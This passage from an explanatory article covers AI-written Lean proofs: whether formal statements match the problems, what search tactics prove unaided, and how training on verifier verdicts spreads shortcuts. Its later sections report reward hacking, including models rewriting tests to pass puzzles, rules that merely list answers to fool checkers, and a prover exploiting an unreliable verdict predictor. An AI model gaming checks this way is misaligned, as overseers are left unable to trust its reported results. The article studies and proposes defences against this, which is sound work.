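4. What remains is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻³.

The number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses the power −4 where the paper uses −3. That sum is also finite, but the extra power requires one more derivative.

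Lean did not check the paper's stronger estimate, but the calculation shows that it is correct. The weaker estimate was enough to prove the main theorem in Lean. The mismatch therefore supports only the claim that Lean did not verify the paper line by line.

The other example is harder to assess. To prove that two solutions of the same problem must coincide, OpenAI's paper bounds a term that involves the pressure. Its bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocity fields in a region of radius about R. The bound in the Lean proof also depends on how steeply that difference varies. Neither bound obviously implies the other. The paper cites a theorem about Riesz transforms, operators that help to recover the pressure from the velocity, in a setting where the theorem takes some work to prove. The Lean proof uses an easier case of that theorem and compensates with an inequality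 that involves the gradient, which is why its bound depends on steepness.

Bastounis and colleagues explain why such differences arise. A system that turns an English proof into Lean revises its attempt until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't reward the system for keeping the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, it pushes the system towards a different one. Their account is convincing, so readers should referee the English paper like any other. It gives no reason to doubt that blow-up occurs, because that result depends on the Lean proof and its main statement.

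Their method may also help detect mismatches. They asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, and it described the discrepancies in a little over three minutes each. They still had to check its answers by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming.

*From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) takes up the criticism and suggests comparing the logical forms of the two statements. Both versions compile, but side by side, the difference between m + 4 and m + 5 derivatives is plain. However, the paper's comparison of the Navier–Stokes estimates was done by hand, and comparing statements does not help when the theorem is the same and only the proofs differ, as with the cubic.

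### What the undecidability theorem shows

Bastounis and colleagues also make a much broader claim, that faithful machine translation is harder than any computational problem. It rests on an example about polynomial equations. Take a numbered list of all the polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ, where k is at least 9. A textbook picks polynomial number e and makes two definitions:

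- nₑ is the least natural number n for which the polynomial has no zero with x₁, …, xₖ all natural numbers.
- rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1).

The textbook then remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1. This is trivial if nₑ exists. But if the polynomial has such a zero for every n, nₑ does not exist and the remark does not refer to anything.

No program can decide for every e whether nₑ exists. A theorem that Matiyasevich completed in 1970 shows that a polynomial equation can encode whether a given program halts on input n. For a suitable polynomial, nₑ therefore exists exactly when some input makes the program run forever. Even a machine that could answer every halting question could not always decide whether such an input exists. It could test the inputs one by one, but the search would never end if the program halts on all of them. Bastounis and colleagues add more layers of "for every" and "there exists"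 to build, for any finite level in a hierarchy of increasingly powerful machines, a version that machines at that level cannot decide.

A translator's wrong guess may not cause an error in Lean. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so nₑ does not exist. But Lean's convention for empty sets makes nₑ equal to 0 and rₑ equal to 1. A proof of the identity then compiles using only the tactic `ring`, even though the textbook's definition is meaningless for this polynomial.

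The mathematics is sound, but the theorem applies only to a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a correct report that none exists. A translator allowed to answer "I don't know" can require a proof that nₑ exists before using it. It will leave some meaningful passages untranslated but avoid this mistake. Bastounis and colleagues themselves accept that a translator must leave some cases open.

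A translator can also formalize the sentence without deciding whether such an n exists. The formal statement "there is a least such n, and the identity holds for 1/(n + 1)" is faithful whether it is true or false. The undecidable question has to be answered only when somebody tries to prove the statement. That limit applies to every prover and to human referees as well. It has not stopped provers from proving hard theorems, because mathematicians seldom define a least number without a reason to think that one exists.

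The theorem rules out a perfect translator but gives little indication of how often real ones fail. The same paper has better evidence on that from a project by Meta. In the spring of 2026 the company said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, examined one book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else.

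Bastounis and colleagues present this failure as a consequence of their theorem, because such systems guess a translation and check whether it compiles. The complaints they quote do not support that link. Those complaints describe ordinary textbook material and involve no undecidable question, and a system can translate badly for much simpler reasons.

### Ways of checking a statement

The most direct remedy is to have experts read the formal statement. Buzzard says that a mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell whether a statement is right, and such a reader would quickly see the zeros in his version of Fermat's Last Theorem. But the visible statement may depend on a lot of other code. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, which still lacks some of the necessary definitions.

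The classification of finite simple groups is an even larger case. Under this theorem, every finite simple group, a basic building block of finite symmetry, belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. The file containing the theorem's statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

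When people review formal statements, they do find faults. A September 2026 review, to which Buzzard contributed, found that two entries in *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem, did not fully specify the objects they were about. The maintainers marked both as incomplete. It helps to review a statement before anyone has a proof. In December 2025 a participant in Lean's Zulip chat urged the community to think seriously about how to specify target theorems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, benefited from a definition that experts had reviewed beforehand.

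Translating the formal statement back into English takes less work and can catch a missing condition, but it adds a second translation that may go wrong. In the weak Goldbach theorem, a model might render the last condition as "p + q − n equals 0". That matches the symbols, but in ordinary English it means p + q = n, so the back-translation would restore the meaning the code had lost and hide the error. Mei and Douglas's statement about the Fresnel zeros had passed a back-translation test despite its contradictory assumptions. Meta also relied mainly on AI systems to check that its textbook translations were faithful.

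An equivalence test uses Lean to compare two formal versions of a problem. Two people or models formalise the problem independently, and a prover tries to show that each version implies the other. For Goldbach, the correct version implies the weak one in a single step, but the reverse would require a proof of the conjecture, so the prover's failure in that direction reveals the fault.

This test can pass two unrelated statements, because any two theorems that Lean can prove are also provably equivalent. A prover can prove each one separately without relating them. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator that replaces "odd" with "prime" in "there are infinitely many odd numbers". Both versions are true, so a strong prover could certify them as equivalent. The test is informative only if the proof of equivalence is short and does not prove either statement along the way. Two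 translators can also make the same mistake, particularly if they are copies of the same model.

A proof can itself be evidence that the formal statement is right. Buzzard considers it by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's version of the classification. If a definition described the wrong sporadic group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would compile. This argument doesn't rule out mistakes that make the list too broad. If one of the definitions fitted every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but have almost no content.

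How strongly a proof suggests that a formal statement is right depends on which faulty versions the prover could also have proved. Suppose a formal version of a known theorem has a 50% chance of stating it correctly, one in ten of the faulty versions is provable, and the prover finds a proof whenever one exists. If the prover succeeds, the chance that the statement is right rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%.

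For an open problem, the same reasoning can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that the formal statement has a 95% chance of being right and a 5% chance of being too weak, and that the prover has a 1% chance of proving the right version and an 80% chance of proving the weak one. If the prover succeeds, the chance that the statement is right is 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.04), or about 19%. A prover's success on a famous problem can therefore be a reason to reread the statement. A short proof strengthens that reason and sometimes reveals the fault. For example, if a proof of Goldbach's conjecture gives 3 and 3 as the two primes for every even number, the formal statement doesn't require the primes to add up to that number.

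## Proofs that consist of calls to automated search

Even when a formal statement matches the problem and its proof is valid, the language model may have contributed very little. Many accepted proofs are just one or two lines that call a search tactic, and on the easiest problems the tactic's name is the whole proof. How much credit the model deserves depends on what the tactic can prove on its own.

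### What the hint supplies

The running example, x² + y² ≥ 2xy, needed one call to `nlinarith` with the hint `sq_nonneg (x - y)`. By hand, the search goes like this:

1. Assume that the claim is false, so x² − 2xy + y² < 0.
2. Expand the hint, (x − y)² ≥ 0, into x² − 2xy + y² ≥ 0.
3. Multiply pairs of known inequalities to get new ones. This example doesn't need any.
4. Treat x², xy and y² as unrelated unknowns, and look for multiples of the inequalities that add up to something impossible. Here one of each is enough, because the same expression would have to be both negative and at least zero.

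The last step is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly even with many inequalities. The hint supplies the expression x − y. Without it, `nlinarith` still adds x² ≥ 0 and y² ≥ 0, because those squares appear in the goal. But if x², y² and xy are treated as unrelated unknowns, the values 1, 1 and 2 satisfy these facts and the negated claim. Multiplying the facts together doesn't produce a contradiction either, so the search fails.

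On other problems the tactic supplies the decisive step. Suppose x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1, and the goal is xy + 1 ≥ x + y. Multiplying x − 1 ≥ 0 by y − 1 ≥ 0 gives xy − x − y + 1 ≥ 0, which rearranges to the goal. `nlinarith` tries that product automatically, so the model only has to write the tactic's name.

Software can also find some of the hints. *IneqAgent* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that tries to write a polynomial as a sum of squares. The prover represents the polynomial by a matrix of coefficients, and if a suitable matrix has no negative eigenvalues, factoring it produces the squares. For x² − 2xy + y², the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and −1s elsewhere, and factoring it gives (x − y)². For larger polynomials, a numerical solver finds an approximate matrix and exact arithmetic then corrects it. Software can therefore find even the hint in the running example without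 a language model.

### What the other tactics search

Lean's other automatic tactics cover different kinds of goals:

- `omega` handles whole numbers with addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. It eliminates unknowns one at a time and uses divisibility. For instance, 2a = 2b + 1 is impossible because 2 divides 2a − 2b but not 1.
- `simp` rewrites the goal with library equations such as x + 0 = x until none of them applies.
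- `decide` and its faster relative `native_decide` settle a claim by calculation, such as whether 104,729 is prime.
- `aesop` builds a tree of possible steps from rules and theorems that library authors have tagged, and explores the most promising branches first.
- `exact?` searches Mathlib as `apply?` does, but accepts only a theorem that finishes the goal.

`grind` is the newest of Lean's general-purpose tactics. *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) describes its main loop. The tactic groups expressions that are known to be equal, so if a = b, it also groups f(a) with f(b). It adds library theorems whose patterns match expressions in the problem. When these steps produce nothing new, it splits the problem into cases, such as x = 0 and x ≠ 0, and continues in each. A single proof can involve thousands of choices about which theorems to add and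 which cases to consider, but the script contains only the word `grind`.

Isabelle's Sledgehammer selects library facts that look relevant to the goal, translates them and the goal into the languages of several outside automatic provers, and runs those provers. If one finds a proof, Sledgehammer uses the facts in that proof to build a proof inside Isabelle, so nobody has to trust the outside prover. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) describes a similar tool for Lean. It proved 34.5% of its test theorems when the developers pooled results from several methods of choosing facts, some of which use a neural network.

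### How much the tactics prove alone

In *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) ran `grind` by itself, without a language model, on the 244 miniF2F test problems. It proved 79 of them (32.4%). They also translated the benchmark into Dafny, a programming language whose verifier passes claims to an SMT solver called Z3. With empty proofs, Dafny verified 95 of the test problems (38.9%). Together the two systems solved 107 (44%).

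One of the 95 problems that Dafny solved is the first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 never have a common factor greater than 1. A person can notice that 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1, so any common factor must divide 1. Dafny proved it without a hint, though it had access to a small library of definitions and facts that Bakšys and colleagues built partly by studying what earlier proof attempts lacked. When they removed the definitions, 142 of the 201 problems that Dafny had solved with empty proofs across the test and validation sets still verified.

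Putnam problems are much harder for automation. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran Sledgehammer alone on the Isabelle versions of the 640 problems in PutnamBench, and it proved 3. Search tactics may finish many steps of the Lean proofs that earned Aleph its perfect score, but they could not have produced that score alone.

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on individual proof steps in *ProofOptimizer*. To create training data, they split proof outlines into about 518,000 small theorems, then used an automation tactic to remove roughly 211,000 (41%) as trivial. The outlines came from a general collection of training problems, not from PutnamBench.

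On inequalities, a solver with no language model can outscore a specialised prover. He and colleagues, the developers of IneqAgent, gave each method two hours per problem on 186 inequalities from competitions, research papers and formalisation projects:

| Method | Language model? | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle's `sos` tactic | No | 22 |
| Maple, a computer algebra system | No | 47 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Yes | 56 |
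| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Yes | 73 |
| Z3 | No | 79 |
| Hilbert | Yes | 141 |
| IneqAgent | Yes | 175 |

Z3 beat both of the small specialised provers. The comparison somewhat favours Z3, because its answers didn't have to pass a proof assistant's check, but these provers were trained specifically to write Lean proofs. The stronger systems did far better than Z3.

A careless baseline can exaggerate how much a tactic can prove. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) reports that `grind` first appeared to prove 1,458 theorems about lists from Lean's library. Many of those theorems carried tags that let `grind` use them automatically, so it proved some of them by citing the theorems themselves. When the researchers limited `grind` to what was available when each theorem was originally proved, the total fell to 439.

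### Taking the tactics away

One way to test how much a prover relies on automation is to remove the automation and see how far the score falls. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on a system that samples five complete proofs and, if all fail, builds on the parts that Lean accepted. In this second phase, software tries a fixed list of tactics on unfinished goals and failed steps. This search completed 12 of the 37 second-phase proofs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 25 of the 53 with GPT-6 Luna. Yet without it, the total number of theorems proved fell by only one for each model, from 212 to 211 with Haiku and from 202 to 201 with Luna.

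The experiment removed only the automatic calls to the tactics, so it doesn't show that the tactics hardly matter. The models could still call the same tactics in their own proofs, and the prompt encouraged them to. Consistent with this, the language-model cost of the search phase rose by 22% with GPT-6 Luna when the model had to find those steps itself.

The IneqAgent experiments have the same limitation. The basic agent could already call `nlinarith`. Adding the sum-of-squares search and two other algebraic methods raised its score only from 168 to 170 of the 186 problems, though it reduced the average cost of a solved problem from 4.7 to 2.9 cents.

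*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) uses 68 problems that don't need strong tactics. They come from the Natural Number Game, which teaches Lean by having players build up arithmetic from Peano's axioms, which define the natural numbers by starting at 0 and repeatedly taking the next number. The problems call for basic moves such as rewriting and induction, without Mathlib, `simp` or `linarith`. Since proofs for this game are easy to find online, Li also scrambled the names of its definitions and theorems to varying degrees, in the extreme case replacing them with random strings. A model that relied on recognising a name like `add_comm` should then do worse.

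GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a statistically significant loss of accuracy when the names were scrambled. Three models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, did not. All five took longer to answer, so the names had helped even the models whose accuracy did not fall significantly.

This is good evidence that some models can write proofs without powerful tactics or familiar names. It is weaker evidence that scrambling doesn't affect them, because the test is small and GPT-5's result was close to the threshold for significance (p = 0.086). Scrambling also leaves the logical structure intact, so a model might still recognise Peano arithmetic. Li found no output that identified it, but a model could follow a familiar pattern without mentioning it.

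### Small changes to easy inequalities

Another test keeps the tactics and changes the problem slightly. For *Ineq-Comp* (2025), Zhao, Geng and colleagues collected 75 inequalities that follow from standard techniques and made two variants of each. The first variant combines the inequality with a copy of itself in new variables, usually by multiplying the two. The second replaces each variable with an expression, such as its square. Someone who can prove the original should find both variants easy.

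These are the results with 3,200 attempts per problem on the 25 originals that use the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and on their variants:

| Prover | Original | Combined with a copy | Variables replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Kimina-Prover, 7B | 80% | 44% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 96% | 84% | 76% |

The way `nlinarith` works helps to explain the drop. For positive numbers, combining the running example with a copy of itself gives (x² + y²)(z² + w²) ≥ 4xyzw. A person would prove the two inequalities separately and multiply them. To finish in one call, a prover can instead supply the squares (xz − yw)² and (xw − yz)², whose sum is the difference between the two sides. Neither square appears in the original proof, so a model that has learned to guess useful squares has to guess new ones.

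Zhao and colleagues found that most of the provers relied on guessing squares. These provers usually called `nlinarith` with `sq_nonneg` hints, even when their English comments named a suitable classical inequality. Only Kimina-Prover applied such inequalities directly. OpenAI's o3, working in ordinary language, reliably split harder combinations into parts, so part of the difficulty seems to be turning a plan into Lean code.

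*FormalMATH* (2025) contains a clear example of a prover that has the right fact but skips the steps that would make it useful. For positive a, b and c, the task is to prove that

1/(a³ + b³ + abc) + 1/(b³ + c³ + abc) + 1/(c³ + a³ + abc) ≤ 1/(abc).

The prover tried to clear the denominators and call `nlinarith` with the squares of a − b, b − c and c − a, but the call failed. The common denominator alone is a polynomial of degree 9 with up to 55 terms. A short proof uses the same squares one at a time. Since (a − b)² ≥ 0, a³ + b³ is at least ab(a + b), so the first denominator is at least ab(a + b + c). The first fraction is then at most c/(abc(a + b + c)), and the three bounds of this kind add up to 1/(abc). The human proof sketched in *FormalMATH* bounds each fraction by 1/(abc), which is too weak by a factor of three.

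Zhao and colleagues also gave models the complete proof of the original inequality and asked them to prove a variant. They conclude that performance remained poor, but their figures are mixed. With 128 attempts, the score of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19% to 16% on combined problems about arithmetic and geometric means, but rose from 33% to 84% on problems that use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It also rose on every other group of variants. Some of the failures therefore came from not finding the original proof rather than being unable to reuse it.

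Training on combined problems helped mainly with problems of the same kind. After Zhao and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-SFT on about 8,000 proofs of such variations, its score on the combined problems in the table rose from 4% to 56%, but it hardly improved on problems built from other inequalities. All of these provers date from 2025 or earlier. IneqAgent has since solved 46 of the 50 competition-style problems in the same benchmark, but those problems test how well a prover handles difficulty in general rather than small changes.

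### Repeated lines and long proofs

Long proofs might seem to be better evidence of reasoning than a single call to a tactic. In the thread Jiang started about DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Floris van Doorn quoted part of a proof in which the model establishes four facts about numbers p, q and r, and then establishes them again. In outline, it looks like this:

```
have h30 : (p : ℤ) = 2 := by omega
-- h31 to h33: three more facts about p, q and r
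have h34 : (p : ℤ) = 2 := by omega
-- h35 to h37: the same three facts
-- h38 opens a smaller proof, which begins:
have h39 : (p : ℤ) = 2 := by omega
-- h40 and h41: two of the three facts once more
```

The four lines after h34 prove only facts that are already available in Lean by that point. Van Doorn joked that the model had certainly learned to take small steps. He was still impressed by its proofs, and contrasted them with those of earlier models, which had felt like "we learned how to provide 2 useful arguments to nlinarith".

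Such padding is common because the verifier reward does not depend on proof length. Gu and colleagues trained a model to shorten proofs while keeping them valid. When applied repeatedly to 194 miniF2F proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, the model reduced their average length from 334 to 75 tokens. For 75 PutnamBench proofs, the average fell from 1,468 to 811.

Only a small part of this was strictly dead code. A standard Lean tool that removes tactics with no effect reduced the miniF2F average only from 334 to 302. The tool wouldn't remove the repeated lines in DeepSeek's proof, because adding a fact to the context counts as an effect even if the fact is already there.

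A shorter proof isn't necessarily better evidence of reasoning. A proof can shrink because someone removed repetition or found a neater argument, but also because one call to `nlinarith` replaced ten explicit steps. A script's length depends mostly on how much work its author leaves to the tactics.

### When it matters who did the work

Proofs found by automated search are good enough for anyone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, add it to a library or verify software. A tactic has to produce a proof term that the kernel accepts, so these proofs are as valid as any others. Mathematicians who write Lean use the same tactics and would think it odd to do algebra by hand just to show that they could. It takes skill to know when `omega` can prove a goal or which squares to give `nlinarith` as hints. Counting these proofs is also reasonable when comparing complete systems, since a customer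 who needs proofs gets the model and the tactics together.

A score meant to measure a model's reasoning also reflects the work of the people who wrote the tactics the model calls. Wang and colleagues improved `grind` by having it briefly try different case splits after its normal search had failed. On a selected set of 44 theorems, the number it proved rose from 39 to 44. A model that answered every problem with `grind` would have gained five problems without changing. Scores from different years are hard to compare for the same reason. For example, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used Lean 4.9.0, which didn't yet have `grind`.

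Comparisons of models should therefore report what the tactics achieve alone, with the same statements, software version and time limit. Bakšys and colleagues did this for Dafny. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 153 of the 244 test problems, but 95 of those count as solved with an empty proof, so the model added 58. This difference is only a rough measure of the model's contribution, because the model could perhaps have proved many of the 95 in detail if it had needed to, and it may have supplied only one small hint on some of the 58.

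## How training on the verdict spreads shortcuts

When developers train a prover on a proof assistant's verdicts, the prover can learn to repeat a shortcut that worked once. Training makes accepted proofs more likely, whether they passed because of a good idea, a powerful tactic or a fault in the checker. Invalid proofs that the checker accepts do the most harm, and the training algorithm can give a single one far more weight than an ordinary success.

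### One false accept among 32 attempts

He and colleagues trained their prover with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same theorem and gives attempt i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where rᵢ is its reward, m is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from 0, the harder the push.

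Suppose the model cannot prove a theorem honestly. Of 32 attempts, 31 fail and one gets a bad proof past the checker. The mean reward is 1/32, or about 0.031, and the standard deviation is √(1/32 × 31/32), or about 0.174. The advantages are then:

- for the false accept, (1 − 0.031)/0.174 ≈ 5.6
- for each honest failure, (0 − 0.031)/0.174 ≈ −0.18

Now suppose the model can prove the theorem, and 15 good proofs pass alongside the bad one. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so all 16 accepted proofs get an advantage of 1. The false accept therefore counts more than five times as much on the theorem the model cannot prove, where it is the only accepted proof. Without it, all 32 rewards for that theorem would have been 0, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

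A large advantage does not guarantee that the trick will spread. He et al. compared the probabilities of accepted proofs before and after training and found that GRPO seldom raised the probability of the proofs that were least likely at the start. A very rare trick may therefore have to succeed several times before it spreads.

Even a rare trick is likely to turn up when the model makes enough attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of a false accept, a group of 32 attempts has about a 3% chance of containing at least one. One pass over 1,000 theorems beyond the model's ability, with one group per theorem, would therefore produce about 30 groups with a false accept. Developers often allow more attempts per problem in evaluation, and the chance of counting such a problem as solved rises to about 64% at 1,024 attempts and over 99.9% at 8,192.

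These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the trick is equally likely to work on every problem. The second assumption is doubtful. If the trick works in 10% of attempts on one problem in a hundred and never on the others, the average is still 0.1%, but only about 1% of problems will be falsely counted as solved, however many samples the developers take.

### A prover trained on an unreliable verdict

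In an experiment with a Lean prover, false accepts increased during training. Lean needed about 420 seconds to check each batch of 1,024 proofs. To save time, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, trained language models to predict Lean's verdict and ran them alongside Lean. When the predictions were ready, training used the verdicts Lean had already returned and the predicted verdicts for the remaining proofs. The researchers later compared the predictions with Lean's verdicts on all the proofs.

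| Predictor | Invalid proofs accepted at step 25 | At step 125 | At step 250 | Prover's pass@1 after about 170 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models that must agree | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 62.2% |
| One language model | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% | 57.6% |
| ModernBERT, a much smaller model | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 48.4% |

The prover started at 53.8% on miniF2F, and training with Lean alone raised it to 62.4%. Training with the weakest predictor left it below its starting score, even though Lean still supplied about a third of the verdicts. The prover did almost as well with the best predictor as with Lean alone, and a second run gave a similar result. Training can therefore still work with a moderate number of wrong verdicts, at least in a short run where Lean also judges many of the proofs.

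The rising error rates do not prove that the prover was exploiting the predictors. A better prover makes subtler mistakes that are harder to recognise, which could explain much of the increase for the best predictor but not the result with ModernBERT, where the prover was getting worse. Lean makes far fewer mistakes than any of these predictors, so a prover trained on Lean's verdicts alone should pick up shortcuts much more slowly.

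### Cheating that starts in the training data

Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by training it on solutions that have passed a check. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a few of those solutions are cheats. The task is an arithmetic puzzle, such as combining 3, 5 and 7 to make 22 (3 × 5 + 7). The model can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target number or rewriting the test so that everything passes. A separate check, which training does not use, records whether the answer is right.

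OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions for the training set, and Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the editable test. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these without being instructed to.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. Several of the others learned to cheat when they were first trained on o4-mini's solutions. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning but cheated on 96% of puzzles by the end. It also cheated more on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Of its solutions that passed the visible tests, another language model flagged 3% as cheating before any of this training and 38% afterward.

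Removing the cheats from the training set kept models from learning to cheat and gave the best real performance of all the remedies tested. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, never learned to cheat even when the cheats were included. A Lean prover normally cannot edit its checker, so these rates do not carry over directly. But developers often build a prover's first training set the same way, by keeping whatever passes, so strict checking matters before reinforcement learning begins.

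### Rules that only list the answers

A shortcut can also satisfy a checker that works as its designers intended. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, described sets of trains to language models and asked for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car", while a shortcut is "train 0 goes east". Both give every train the right direction, so a checker that tests only the directions accepts both.

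To tell shortcuts from general rules, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars but kept their colours and other features. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a rule about train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed with the original names and failed with the new ones. This test needs only the model's answer, so it works on closed models whose reasoning isn't visible.

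Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, divided into four levels of difficulty. These are the results for models that Helff and colleagues believe had reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards:

| Model | Shortcuts in all 1,000 tasks | Shortcuts in the hardest 250 | Real rules found in the hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
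| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1, 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |

On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano found a real rule 3% of the time and gave a shortcut 74% of the time. The original checker would have scored GPT-5 nano at about 77% and GPT-5 at about 50%, ranking the much weaker model first.

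Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts from models they classed as trained without automatically checked rewards, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral 3 family. They conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with such rewards. The comparison is weakened because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and because the Olmo 3 models had this kind of training but gave no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which had more of it, gave 13 shortcuts.

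Their training experiment is better evidence, because they trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model twice and changed only the checker. In the run with the original names, performance under both checkers improved together until about step 250. After that, the reward from the original checker kept rising while performance on the renamed tasks levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared in the run that used renamed tasks for the reward. The experiment shows that the weak checker caused the shortcuts, though it included only one run with each checker, on one family of puzzles.

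Some shortcuts looked like proper rules but just listed a car from every eastbound train, as in "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 1_1", and so on. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded concealment. A simpler explanation is that the task required a rule, and a list written as a rule fits that format. Lean provers face similar pressure when a formal statement is weaker than the problem.

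### Equal scores and different habits

Models trained with two different rewards can score equally well on the training task and still behave differently. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to disprove false claims made by removing one assumption from a true theorem. For example, "every prime greater than 2 is odd" would become "every prime is odd". A counterexample has to satisfy the remaining assumptions and break the conclusion, as 2 does here. A short Python program checks each part. The model can also answer NONE, meaning it has no counterexample to offer.

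The dense reward gives partial credit for each part of the check, and the sparse reward looks only at the conclusion. For the claim that every prime is odd, correctly formatted answers would earn:

| Answer | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2, which is prime and even | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4, which is even but not prime | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3, which is prime but odd | 0.35 | 0 |
| NONE | −0.20 | 0 |

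The sparse and dense versions of the model each found valid counterexamples to about 50% of 201 new false claims, up from 30% for the original model. Zouak and colleagues then gave both versions 347 true theorems in the same style of prompt to test whether they would identify the theorems as true. The sparse version identified 65% of them and the dense version 34%. The gap averaged 33 percentage points over four training runs.

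The rewards explain the difference. Under the dense reward, a bad guess such as 3 earns more than NONE, so the model learns always to guess. Under the sparse reward, both earn 0, so the model loses nothing by answering NONE. The sparse version answered NONE to only 10% of the false claims, so it had not simply learned to call every theorem true, which would get full marks on this test.

When Zouak and colleagues instead asked whether each theorem was true or false, the averages were 75% and 71%, and the dense version did better in one of the four runs. The dense version seems to have kept much of its ability to recognise a true theorem but learned not to use that ability when the prompt resembled those in its training.

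The sparse reward is also flawed, since it gives 4 the same reward as 2. After sparse training, 59% of the model's answers broke the conclusion, but only 50% were valid counterexamples, compared with 30% on both measures for the original model. Partial credit is also appealing for training Lean provers, but these results suggest testing what other behavior it reinforces.

### Rewarding the plan, or the unusual proof

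DeepSeek added a consistency reward early in the training of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The model first breaks a theorem into intermediate claims, and the reward penalises a final proof that leaves them out. DeepSeek reported that this reward improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need several steps. It might also discourage a model from dropping its plan and trying a single tactic call instead.

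However, a proof can contain every planned claim without proving them all. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, asked two language models to review only the outline of DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof, and both judged the outline correct. The fault was an `apply?` in place of the proof of a true inequality, so a reward for following the plan would not have caught it.

He and colleagues changed the reward for a different reason. Ordinary GRPO mostly reinforced proofs their model was already likely to write, so they reduced the reward for accepted proofs by up to 25%, with the largest reductions for the most likely ones. With this change and a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the model solved 8,023 of 9,600 training theorems during one pass, compared with 7,860 under ordinary GRPO. The new reward helped most when the model had many attempts at each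 theorem, but slightly reduced its success with one or two.

This method relies on He and colleagues' assumption that the verifier is perfect. If a false accept is the only success in its group, the extra weight for unusual proofs makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. But suppose the 15 most likely attempts in a group of 32 are good proofs and the least likely attempt is a false accept. The bad proof then gets an advantage of about 1.4, while the good ones average just under 1. The extra weight therefore also helps unusual tricks spread.

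### False theorems as alarms

After the DeepSeek episode, GasStationManager proposed planting false theorems in the training set. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it is at fault and the developers know to stop. They could also plant a theorem together with its negation and watch for proofs of both. The negation has to cover the whole statement, including its assumptions. Otherwise, contradictory assumptions would make both provable even with a sound checker.

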